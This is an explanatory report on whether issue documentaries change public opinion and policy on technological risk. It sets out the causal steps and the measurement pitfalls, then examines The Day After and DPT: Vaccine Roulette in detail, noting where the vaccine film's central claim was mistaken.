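# Do Documentaries Change Public Attitudes and Policy on Technological Risk?

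## How a film could change opinion and policy, and why this is hard to show

An issue documentary is a non-fiction film that presents a public problem, and an advocacy documentary also argues for a remedy. American film-makers were producing such films by the 1930s, including Pare Lorentz's *The Plow That Broke the Plains*, about the social and economic effects of the Dust Bowl. Many now come with an impact campaign of organised screenings, discussion guides, petitions and lobbying. Several of the best known deal with technological risk, meaning possible harm from technologies such as nuclear weapons, gas drilling, vaccines or artificial intelligence (AI), or from how they are used. People disagree about whether these films change what the public thinks or what governments do.

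Campaigners tend to believe that documentaries change opinion and policy. A favourite example is *Gasland* (2010), which many credit with local bans on fracking (releasing gas from shale rock with pressurised water and chemicals). In it, the director Josh Fox filmed people near gas wells setting fire to their tap water. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to rouse the public about AI, draw the same lesson from *The Day After* (1983), a television drama about nuclear war, Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) and *Blackfish* (2013), about captive orcas. Lawmakers have acknowledged a film's influence at least once. In 1969 NBC broadcast *The Wolf Men*, which showed hunters pursuing Alaskan wolves from aircraft. Congress banned the practice in 1971, and the Senate's report on the bill credited the film with generating "significant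 public support". Isler (2014), who tells this story in *Beyond the Box Office*, presents it as a rarity.

Sceptics answer that such films mainly reach people who already agree with them. InsideHook's *Michael Moore's "Fahrenheit 11/9"* describes a New York premiere at which the audience gave Moore, the best-known maker of left-wing advocacy documentaries in the United States, a standing ovation before the film had started. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a film can leave most people's opinions unchanged and still help those who already agree with it to organise.

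### The steps between a film and a policy

For a film to change opinion, people first have to see it or hear about it. A month after the national release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, despite heavy news coverage of Gore, only 4% of American adults had seen it, according to a *Los Angeles Times* poll that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet cites in his introduction to Hirsch (2007), a report on three documentary campaigns. Many more people hear about a film without seeing it. Nisbet found that *An Inconvenient Truth* drew more media attention than the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main scientific assessment at the time.

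The film then has to affect what people know or believe. Persuasion means changing what someone believes to be true or which side they take. In a 749-person experiment reported by The Debrief, Stanford University researchers compared people who watched a drama about incarceration with people who watched unrelated films. Those who saw the prison film became more supportive of criminal justice reform, whatever their politics.

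Salience is how much people think and talk about an issue, whichever side they take. Scholars call the media's influence on it agenda-setting. An issue can have low salience even when most people agree on it. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI, yet when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers argue that organised interests settle the outcome on issues that voters rank so low. A film that changed nobody's opinion could therefore still matter if it led people to rank its subject higher.

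Fewer viewers usually go on to take action themselves. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, followed people who had seen *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a British film that mixes documentary footage with scenes set in a climate-ravaged 2055. Ten to fourteen weeks later, 27.8% said that because of the film they were trying to raise awareness among people they knew. Another question found that 12.3% had written to a politician because of it, and 4.3% (seven people) had become active in a campaigning group. Fewer people act partly because attitudes are only one influence on behaviour. In a second paper, Howell cites the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions also depend on social norms and on how much control they feel they have. Tenants who left the film eager to insulate their homes found that the decision was their landlord's.

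Mobilisation is public collective action such as protests, meetings and petitions, and it generally needs organisers. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Reel Impact*, the political scientist David Whiteman describes how Wisconsin environmentalists used *From the Ground Up*, a 1992 video about proposed mines. They carried televisions and video recorders into bars, and showed the video at churches and county fairs. A three-week tour reached 1,100 people in 22 communities and, in Whiteman's judgement, helped spur the legislature to pass a moratorium on mining.

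Finally, a film can sometimes reach officials directly. In Chapel Hill, North Carolina, public housing tenants took an amateur video of cockroaches and raw sewage to the local housing advisory board, which gave an unsatisfactory response. The town council did nothing. The tenants then sent the same footage to the federal housing department, whose officials intervened, and the town agreed for the first time to spend its own money on maintaining the homes. Timing may matter as well as audience. Borum Chattoo and Jenkins (2017), who studied documentaries in American policy-making, argue that public support can be decisive at particular points in the policy process.

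A film that succeeds at one step may still fail at the next. In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) found that even screenings of *Gasland* led to fracking bans only indirectly, by contributing to local organising. *Tactics In Practice*, Faunalytics' review of research on vegan documentaries, concludes that these films can make people want to eat less meat but do not consistently get them to do it.

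An effect can also fade. Persistence is how much of it remains weeks, months or a year after viewing. Before watching *The Age of Stupid*, 85.7% of Howell's respondents agreed that they could do something to stop climate change getting worse. The figure rose to 93.6% straight after the film and fell to 87.8% at the follow-up, which was not significantly different from the starting point.

A film can also cause backlash, in which the film or its messenger moves opinion or policy against the film's message. In a mild case at the same cinema, 11.3% of viewers left less convinced that there was any point in cutting their own emissions. A drop in support after a film counts as backlash only if the film or its messenger caused it. The share of viewers who believed it was worth lobbying politicians about the climate fell from 89.0% before the film to 82.8% at the follow-up, but the scandal over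 British MPs' expenses broke in between, and Howell thinks it may explain the fall.

### Why viewers, door surveys and polls mislead

Self-selection makes it hard to measure a film's influence by comparing people who saw it with people who did not, because people who already care about an issue are more likely to see the film. Of Howell's 241 cinemagoers, 81.7% were "very concerned" about climate change before the film, and 61.8% had given money in the past year to a group campaigning on it. If they had been compared with the general public only afterwards, these existing differences would have looked like effects of the film.

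Statistical adjustment for party affiliation can still leave political differences between people who saw a film and people who didn't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *"Fahrenheit 9/11" Viewers and Limbaugh Listeners About Equal in Size* found that 41% of those who had seen Moore's 2004 film about George W. Bush said it made them think worse of him, and that three fifths of those who said so were already Democrats. A third of the independents who saw it also said it made them think worse of Bush. But they were much more liberal than other independents, and three times as many of them had backed Gore as Bush in 2000.

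Self-selection can hide a film's effect as well as create the appearance of one. Viewers who choose the highest level of concern on a survey before the film cannot choose a higher one afterwards, so the film may appear to have no effect even if it would have made less committed viewers much more concerned.

Asking people as they leave the cinema whether the film changed them invites social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer they think the researcher or society approves of. In Howell's survey, the share who were "very concerned" rose from 81.7% to 83.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, yet 82.6% said that the film had increased their concern. Some of that gap arose because people who were already "very concerned" had no higher answer to choose, as Howell had expected. Some may be courtesy to a film they liked, which she also warns about. The same doubt applies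 to a figure that the Center for Media & Social Impact (2026), a research centre at American University, published for *unseen*, a film about an undocumented student with a disability: 83% of audience members said it made them "think differently about an important issue". The researchers questioned people who had come to screenings, so the figure is better evidence that viewers were well disposed to the film than that it changed their minds.

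Larger surveys of this type have the same problem. Jones (2022), in *Achieving an intimacy of knowledge and effect?*, analysed answers from 1,496 Europeans. Sixty per cent said a documentary had changed how they thought about an issue, 25% said one had led them to take action, and 19% said one had changed their lifestyle or behaviour. Frequent documentary viewers made up 72% of the sample, compared with 13% of citizens across the European Union. Jones also points out that people over-report behaviour that others approve of, so the 19% figure is probably the least reliable of the three. Faunalytics found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller effects.

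National polls avoid the problem of self-selected audiences, but they also reflect everything else that happens in the country. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reported that 36% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in March 2006, two months before *An Inconvenient Truth* reached cinemas, and 41% did a year later. The film could have caused the increase, but concern had also risen before its release, by ten points between 2004 and 2006, a period that included Hurricane Katrina, and from 24% to 40% between 1997 and 2000, during the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty. The increase after the film is also uncertain because a margin of error of three points on each poll means roughly four on the change between them, so the true rise may have been as small as one point.

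The measured change in opinion also depends on the pollster. The Conversation's *Ten years on* cites a Pew poll in which the share of Americans blaming human activity for global warming rose from 41% to 50% in the months after the film's release. On Gallup's question about the causes, the figure rose from 58% to 61% over a similar period, returning to its 2003 level. When 4% of adults had seen the film, viewing alone could have added at most four points to any national figure, and only if it had converted every viewer. Any larger rise must have come through news coverage and conversation, or from some other cause.

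### What each kind of study can show

In a before-and-after survey, such as Howell's, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after they see a film. This shows how far viewers' attitudes moved and, with a follow-up, whether the change lasted. But Howell's survey had no control group of comparable people who didn't see the film, so it can't separate the film's effect from that of the expenses scandal. Only 162 of the 241 participants answered the last questionnaire, and they had been slightly more concerned than the rest from the start.

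A randomised experiment supplies the missing comparison group. Researchers assign people at random to watch either the film or something unrelated. The two groups should then be alike on average in politics, prior concern and everything else, so any later difference between them can be attributed to the film, within a margin of chance error that statisticians can calculate. Experimenters can also ask participants to take a small action instead of stating an opinion. In *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of pro-China videos with 8,600 American participants, the researchers invited participants to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government.

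The weakness of an experiment is that its participants watch what they are given. The same paper cites a finding by Egami and colleagues that the people whom China's state broadcaster CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it. An experiment can therefore measure, quite accurately, an effect that hardly anyone will experience outside it. *Persuading the Enemy*, a study of partisan media, combines free choice and forced exposure to estimate a programme's effect on the people who would choose to watch it separately from its effect on everyone else. Experiments also tend to test only the early steps, since it is much easier to assign films to individuals than to towns and their councils.

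Researchers can study the later steps by comparing places, since a film may open in only some cities or activists may screen it in only some towns. A method called difference-in-differences compares the change over time in exposed places with the change in unexposed ones. Suppose petitions rise from 10 to 16 a month in towns that had a screening and from 10 to 14 in towns that did not. The estimated effect of the film is two petitions a month, because the other four would have come anyway. Jacobsen used the uneven release of *An Inconvenient Truth* to estimate its effect on purchases of carbon offsets, in a study that Vasi and colleagues consider arguably the most rigorous work on activist cinema. The method assumes that both sets of places would have changed in parallel without the film, which is doubtful if the towns that book it are the ones that already have activists.

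Whiteman objects to the emphasis on audiences. As Nisbet relates the argument, a film may invigorate a campaigning group while the group is still helping to make it, and officials may react to a film before its release. Surveys and experiments on viewers would miss these effects. Interviews and case studies can detect them, but they rely on people who often have a stake in the film's reputation.

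### Reading effect sizes

When an outcome is a share of people, researchers report the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. In Howell's survey, the rise from 85.7% to 93.6% is 7.9 percentage points. Calling it a 9% increase is also correct but sounds bigger.

When the outcome is a score, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Howell counted how many of 20 listed actions each person had taken because of *The Age of Stupid*. The average was 1.9 and the standard deviation 2.4. If another film's viewers averaged 2.5 actions with the same spread, the gap of 0.6 would be a quarter of a standard deviation. When scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 60% of the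 other group. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it corresponds to a difference of about 12 percentage points.

Standardised figures need some care. Howell's counts of actions are not normally distributed. Of her respondents, 40% had done nothing because of the film and about 12% had taken five actions or more, so the average of 1.9 describes few of them. Opinions in a like-minded audience also have a small standard deviation, so the same shift produces a larger standardised figure than it would in a mixed audience. Most of the available numbers come from famous films.

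## The Day After (1983): a television drama about nuclear war

On Sunday 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a two-hour film about a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. It follows a doctor, a farming family, some students and an airman in and around Kansas City and the nearby university town of Lawrence, Kansas, from the last days before the war through the missile strikes and the radiation sickness and looting that follow. Presidents and generals barely appear, and viewers never learn who fired first. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how Americans received the film, the film-makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union.

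*The Day After* is fiction, but its makers meant it to serve much the same purpose as a documentary. They called it a public service announcement, and the writer, Edward Hume, worked from government reports on the effects of nuclear weapons and from books by disarmament campaigners. Anti-nuclear groups ran what would now be called an impact campaign around it, with viewing parties, discussion guides and a manual for members dealing with local reporters. Researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast, which they have done for few documentaries. Campaigners still cite the film, and people behind *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI risk, have taken it as a model.

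As a network television drama, *The Day After* also avoided the self-selection that limits most documentaries. In GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), the producer and media scholar David Craig observes that people switch channels from news to entertainment. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told the *New York Times* that he didn't want to preach to the converted. He wanted to reach viewers waiting for a repeat of *The Flying Nun*, an old comedy series.

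The ratings company Nielsen estimated that 46% of American homes with a television, or nearly 39 million, had *The Day After* on. The usual estimate of about 100 million viewers assumes about two and a half viewers per home. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, or about two per home. Even the lower figure is a third of the population, whereas *An Inconvenient Truth* had reached 4% of adults after a month.

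The broadcast came at a tense time in the Cold War. In March President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and in September the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner. Early in November the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the start of a nuclear attack. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* reports that the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany at about the same time. The dispute over these "Euromissiles" had already deadlocked arms talks.

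At home a large movement was calling for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and up to eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in polls. Reagan's appointees had tried to calm the public by suggesting that people could survive a nuclear war, and one defence official recommended sheltering in a ditch covered with doors and earth. The film directly contradicted the idea that nuclear war was survivable. However, Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast.

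ABC followed the film with a live edition of its discussion programme *Viewpoint*, hosted by Ted Koppel. George Shultz, the secretary of state, spoke first and said the film showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", and that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. A panel then argued about deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by keeping the power to retaliate. The astronomer Carl Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with petrol, one holding nine thousand matches and the other seven thousand. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, called the film simple-minded and complained about making policy by "scaring ourselves to death".

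Both sides had expected the film to change minds. One freeze campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". In a White House memorandum titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) told Reagan's counsellor Edwin Meese that the film could have "a significant effect on public opinion".

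### What the surveys found

The publicity gave researchers weeks of warning, and many had questionnaires ready before the broadcast. Fiske (1986) reviewed their results in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, written for an Institute of Medicine symposium. The results varied considerably with what the researchers asked.

The clearest change was in salience. People said they spent more time thinking about nuclear war, and far fewer said they put it out of their minds. In a 1985 study in the *Journal of Politics*, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the increase was greatest among less-educated viewers and also appeared among people who had read newspaper articles about the film or talked about it. The increase had faded within several weeks.

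The film's effect on how people rated nuclear war against other worries is less certain. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, telephoned 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. Viewing made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as a main concern, but did not change how they rated nuclear war against inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. With only 92 people in the first group, the survey could have missed a modest change.

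The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak produced the best-known audience research, including an article in *American Psychologist* in 1985. Their fuller account, *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), reports a survey that questioned the same people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the controversy around the film, which is plausible given how widely magazines and television debated it. But the same weeks brought news of the Euromissiles, and no group had escaped both the film and the news. Comparing viewers with non-viewers may therefore understate the combined effect of the film and the controversy, while attributing every change to them would overstate it.

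The evidence on whether the film made people more worried is mixed. Schofield and Pavelchak describe a depressive reaction, in which people felt more passive about the prospect of nuclear war and less inclined to want to survive one. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. They did not explain the purpose, and they waited until the end to ask who had watched. Only the students who had seen the film became significantly more anxious, which suggests that the film itself had an effect, not just the publicity around it. The panic that psychiatrists had warned of did not happen. Telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls, and a random survey of parents the following night, reported in *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear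 Holocaust Film* (1986), indicated that the film had not been very upsetting overall.

Feldman and Sigelman, and a separate team led by Stuart Oskamp, found that after the film people were considerably more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care, their own chances of survival and the prospects of rebuilding the country. Young and politically inexperienced people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. Even before the film, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s.

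Support for arms control did not change. Fiske cites more than a dozen papers, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country and follow-ups from minutes to months, and none found an effect on nuclear policy preferences. The most direct test was a national survey by Crossen and colleagues, first reported by Adams (1984) in *Before and After "The Day After"*. On the evening of the broadcast, Crossen and colleagues interviewed 510 people before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze and opposition to unilateral disarmament did not change, even after adjusting for age, education, sex and party. The one significant shift was in Reagan's favour. The share of people who declined to say whether he or his likely Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards.

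Because the interviews before and after the film were only a few hours apart, other events had little time to affect the results. But the people interviewed beforehand had already been exposed to weeks of publicity, so the starting figures included any effect it had. The samples were also so small that a real change of four or five points in support for the freeze could have been mistaken for chance. In an audience of 80 million, four points would be more than three million people.

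A few results differ. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) found that the 63 students tested before and after the film became more negative about nuclear weapons, while students who had not watched became more favourable to nuclear war. Steyaert had expected viewers to lose the will to oppose nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a way out. A study of so few undergraduates is weaker evidence than the national survey.

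Schofield and Pavelchak found that people were more willing to take part in anti-nuclear activity after the broadcast, especially if they had watched it. Not much action followed. Viewers called an anti-nuclear telephone line and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' disarmament group, but mostly to ask for information. A group formed around the film organised a candlelit vigil in Lawrence, which more than 500 people attended.

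Accounts of the telephone response differ. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count their calls, while Fiske, drawing on Schofield and Pavelchak, says there was no flood of calls. The count would be weak evidence of public opinion in any case, because the script in the Reagan Library's *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983) had operators tell callers that nothing mattered more to the president than preventing nuclear war, and then ask whether he was "on the right track" in trying to reduce nuclear weapons.

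### Why opinion on policy barely moved

Fiske puts support for a mutual freeze at 77%, which left few people for the film to convert. That only partly explains the lack of change, because views on defence spending and trust in the government's handling of war and peace had plenty of room to shift and did not change either.

Nelson and Slem found that students' views on arms control were associated with their beliefs about whether the Soviet Union sincerely wanted it and whether nuclear superiority mattered. *The Day After* addressed neither question, so a viewer could come away more horrified by nuclear war and still think that a large arsenal was the best way to prevent one. Those who predicted that the film would increase support for a nuclear freeze had assumed that fear of the weapons would turn into opposition to them.

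The White House used this gap. According to *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016), the administration avoided publicly attacking the film and worked with private conservative groups to shift the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to how to prevent it, where supporters of a strong defence had a better case. Shultz turned to prevention within minutes of the film's end. Two days later Reagan said the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". Some of the people Adams's team interviewed after the broadcast may have already heard Shultz, which would help explain why the only shift favoured the president.

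Viewers also interpreted the film to fit their existing views. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two politically active families. The Levys, who supported deterrence, saw propaganda meant to disarm the country, and the Bartons, who supported the freeze, saw a slap in the face for the complacent. Fiske argues that making an issue salient usually has this effect, because people dwell on it and their existing feelings grow stronger. She found much the same pattern in a study, done more than a decade earlier, of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. That film raised anxiety but did not change policy preferences, so the result for *The Day After* is probably not peculiar to drama.

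The film may also have discouraged some of the people it frightened. Anti-nuclear activists differed from other Americans less in their opinions than in how often they thought about the issue and in their belief that citizens could do something about it. The broadcast got people thinking about the issue, but Schofield and Pavelchak found that people's confidence in their own political influence fell. Adams's survey and most others found no change in that confidence.

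### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 10 October, nearly six weeks before the public saw it. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* for that day (Reagan, 1983) that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must "do all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

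Others credit the film with much more influence. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* calls it a wake-up shriek for the president. The article links the screening to a speech soon afterwards in which he hoped to see nuclear weapons "banished from the face of the Earth", and then to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the class of missile that included the Pershing II. Craig's book on the film is subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*. Meyer said in 2010 that it was a myth that Reagan had sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty.

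Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) makes a more careful claim, attributing Reagan's more conciliatory language about the Soviet Union in early 1984 to the events of the previous autumn as a whole, including the film. The dates fit this claim and its rivals equally well. Able Archer took place in early November, and by 18 November Reagan had also received a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which the military had been preparing at his request since October 1981. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day calls the briefing "a most sobering experience" and describes the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them no one intended to do so. He also wrote of the ABC film, "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda but we're going to take it over".

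The film may still have influenced Reagan, who later remarked on how closely the briefing's sequence of events matched the film's. It may have helped him picture what the generals were describing. But by Military History Now's own account, he had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and his staff had kept this quiet. At most the film strengthened a conviction he already held, as it did for the families on the *NewsHour*.

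The film's link to the 1987 treaty is weaker. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, too late to explain the change of tone in early 1984, but he is a far better explanation than a television film for an agreement reached nearly four years after that change. In November 1981, before ABC had finished the film, Reagan had already proposed eliminating the class of missile the treaty covered. After seeing the film he went ahead with the missile deployments in Europe, believing they would push the Soviets back to the negotiating table, and more than a year passed before talks resumed. Overpeck concludes that the film "had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy". He adds that it may have led Reagan to speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, which few freeze campaigners would have counted as a success.

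Any influence the film had on Reagan was separate from the public's reaction. He saw it before it was broadcast, and the surveys give no sign that the broadcast created new public demand for arms control. The audience studies therefore can't settle whether the film influenced him. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that films change policy by rousing the public, which is the lesson AI campaigners tend to draw. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak as evidence that films can raise salience and mobilise people. The study supports the claim about salience, but on mobilisation it measured people's intentions to act, not whether they acted.

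It is easy to show a film to one official, but its effect depends on who that person is and what they already believe. The effect on a president can't be measured against a control group, so the evidence has to come from diaries, memoirs and dates. For other officials there is even less evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had their own screening, and a government adviser who was there told Meyer that they sat as if they had turned to stone. His account doesn't include whether they decided anything differently afterwards.

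## DPT: Vaccine Roulette (1982): a film that changed law on a mistaken claim

*DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary broadcast nineteen months before *The Day After*, had a much clearer effect on the law. WRC-TV, NBC's Washington station, aired it on 19 April 1982, and the network's *Today* show then carried excerpts nationally. In it Lea Thompson, the station's consumer reporter, argued that a routine childhood vaccine was causing brain damage and that the medical profession had ignored the evidence. The claim about brain damage, which was central to the film, was almost certainly wrong. Within five years Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which still governs how Americans claim compensation for most vaccine injuries.

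The DPT vaccine, also called DTP, protected against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Manufacturers made the pertussis part from whole killed bacteria, and it often caused reactions. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, a medical review, reports that about half the children who received it had minor reactions such as fever or a sore injection site. Between 3% and 4% cried inconsolably for an hour or more, and about 0.06% had a seizure brought on by fever. These episodes were frightening but normally passed without lasting harm.

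Thompson's film opened with a heartbeat playing over pictures of severely disabled children, according to Discover's *Why Americans Fear They're Playing Vaccine Roulette*. Their mothers then told their stories. Conis (2011) points out in *Calling the Shots*, a history of American vaccination, that these stories share a plot in which a mother senses that something is wrong, her doctor tells her not to worry, and the child comes to terrible harm. Evelyn Gaugart said she had doubted whether her daughter Polly was well enough for the shot. The doctor gave it anyway, and the next morning Polly had a major seizure in her arms. Viewers had no way of knowing how many babies have a first seizure at that age without a recent vaccination.

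Thompson told viewers that one child in 7,000 suffered serious adverse effects, but she counted high fevers and inconsolable crying along with seizures, brain damage and death. Estimates at the time put the risk of severe brain damage between about one in 100,000 shots and one in a million. *Lea Thompson and Her Vaccine Roulette* (2016), a post on the pro-vaccine website Vaxopedia, singles out Robert Mendelsohn, one of the film's dissenting experts, for criticism. He had written *Confessions of a Medical Heretic* and also doubted the need for measles and mumps vaccines.

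Some of Thompson's points were fair. When the vaccine scientist Saul Krugman said that earlier convulsions were no reason to withhold the shot, she read out the American Academy of Pediatrics' handbook, which advised against giving it to children who had had them. Others were not, such as her report that Sweden and West Germany had given up the vaccine without suffering epidemics. *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (Gangarosa et al., 1998) compared countries that kept DTP coverage high with countries, including those two, where campaigns against the vaccine had disrupted it. Pertussis was 10 to 100 times less common where coverage stayed high.

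### From the broadcast to the Act

Doctors accused Thompson of "journalistic malpractice", and anxious parents flooded them with calls. Thousands more rang the station to say that the vaccine had harmed their children too. Staff put some of the callers in touch with one another, and a few of them founded a campaigning group, Dissatisfied Parents Together, whose initials matched the vaccine's. Within weeks one of the founders testified at a Senate hearing. The hearing was originally about cuts to immunisation funding, but Senator Paula Hawkins, whose son had caught polio from the polio vaccine, devoted much of it to parents and the risks of vaccination.

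Lawsuits then multiplied. Murray (1987), in *DTP Vaccine Related Injury*, counts 140 against the vaccine's three manufacturers between 1978 and 1984, more than half of them in 1984 alone. Plaintiffs claimed $1.3 billion that year, more than 20 times the value of DTP sales, according to a calculation quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Awards were much smaller, but large enough to alarm insurers. In 1984 an Idaho jury gave $1.2 million to the family of a child with a rare brain disorder, after the parents argued that a rival company had made a safer type of pertussis vaccine.

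Two of the three manufacturers, Wyeth and Connaught, withdrew from the general market. In 1984 the third, Lederle, rejected two batches that failed its quality standards, and the country ran short of vaccine. The price of a dose rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $2.80 in 1984 and $11.24 by August 1986, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) attributed the big jump to liability insurance. At a congressional hearing on the shortage, reported by the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet, Representative Henry Waxman asked Lederle's president why a dose that cost 20 cents to make sold for $2.80.

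By then the parents, the paediatricians and the companies all wanted Congress to act, but disagreed about lawsuits. Hawkins's 1985 bill would have set up a compensation scheme and still let families sue, so the manufacturers opposed it. A rival bill would have limited damages and taken away the right to sue, so the parents opposed that. The Reagan administration's proposal capped damages. All three bills died in committee. A compromise passed in the autumn of 1986 as part of a larger health package, and Reagan signed it on 14 November. He disliked the compensation scheme, but Conis reports that he wanted another provision in the package, which let companies export drugs that American regulators had not approved.

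Under the Act, an injured person must file a claim against the government before suing the manufacturer. Officials called special masters decide claims in what is now called the vaccine court, and a tax on each dose funds the awards. Claimants don't have to prove fault. If an injury listed in an official table began within a set time after the shot, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. The Act set compensation for a death at $250,000. Anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue the manufacturer, while those who reject the court's decision may still sue, within limits. The Act also required doctors to record certain reactions and report them to federal authorities, and to give parents written information about risks. It ordered a scientific review of the alleged injuries.

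The manufacturers got much of the relief they wanted. Pink Sheet later reported that lawsuits over DTP had fallen from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, and that the vaccine's price had come down.

### How much the film caused

IRE, an association of investigative journalists, says in an archive entry that Thompson's research "resulted in lawsuits and legislation". Lawsuits and legislation did follow the film, but much of this activity had started before it.

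The scare began in Britain, where researchers in 1974 described 36 children who had suffered severe neurological illness after DTP, as *Vaccine Hesitancy* recounts. Newspapers and television took up the story. By 1978 only about 30% of British children were protected against pertussis, according to Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*, and three epidemics followed. Parents were already campaigning for compensation by 1973. An article in the *British Medical Journal* helped them by arguing that a society which asks individuals to take a small risk partly for everyone's benefit owes something to those who are harmed. *A Disability Act?* follows the parents' campaign to the Vaccine Damage Payments Act of 1979. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* (Baker, 2003) treats the dispute as one that spread from Britain to other countries. Gordon Stewart, a leading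 British critic of the vaccine, appeared in Thompson's film.

American families had been suing vaccine makers since at least the 1960s. In 1975 a senior federal health official was already considering foreign compensation schemes, and the next year Congress made the government liable for injuries from a mass vaccination against swine flu, which led to some 4,000 claims. In 1981, a year before the film, a large British study estimated that DTP caused lasting brain damage once in 310,000 doses. That study and the Idaho verdict could explain the surge of suits in 1984 about as well as the film does. One of the changes in state law also came before the film. Marge Grant, a Wisconsin mother who appears in it, had already helped persuade legislators there to amend the exemption for parents who objected to vaccination. Conis's source for this is the film.

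Thompson's contribution is easier to see in the parents' group, which grew directly out of the calls to her station. The group asked for compensation, better studies of adverse reactions, information for parents and a safer vaccine. The first three are recognisable in the Act, and *How to Respond to Misinformation From the Anti-Vaccine Movement* credits the group and the American Academy of Pediatrics with work on the original draft. Congress would probably have done something about the vaccine supply anyway, because the companies and the administration were pressing for it. Britain got its compensation law without Thompson's help. But without organised parents, Congress might well have settled for a cap on damages. The film therefore probably affected what the law contained more than whether there was one, though nobody can test this.

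The film seems to have had little effect on vaccination itself. Gangarosa and colleagues list the United States with Hungary, Poland and East Germany among the countries that kept coverage high, although *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and patient self-advocacy* describes widespread refusal of DTP and a return of the diseases to epidemic levels. About 96% of American children starting school around 1980 had had their shots. In 2005, Colgrove and Bayer reported in *Could it happen here?* that coverage for routine childhood vaccines was higher than ever, despite two decades of controversy. One likely reason is that every state required the vaccines for school, while Britain did not. American parents could be frightened and still have their children vaccinated, just as viewers of *The Day After* became more worried about nuclear war without changing their minds about policy.

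### What later research found

The 1981 British study was the strongest evidence for the film's claim. Its figure of one in 310,000 doses comes to about one child in 100,000 after three doses, which is how Park reports it in an undergraduate thesis on the controversy. But babies also develop serious neurological illness without a recent vaccination, so the question is whether they do so more often after one. An English judge, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, framed the issue that way in 1988 and found the case unproven. Vaxopedia's *Everyone knows that the DPT vaccine caused a lot of vaccine injuries* (2018) notes that British claims were failing while similar American ones were driving companies out of the market.

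The review ordered by the 1986 Act came out in 1991 and reached two main conclusions, according to a summary in the records of the Alaska Legislature (1991). There was not enough evidence to link DTP with permanent neurological damage. The evidence was also consistent with the vaccine causing acute encephalopathy, a sudden disturbance of brain function, at a rate between zero and 10.5 cases per million doses.

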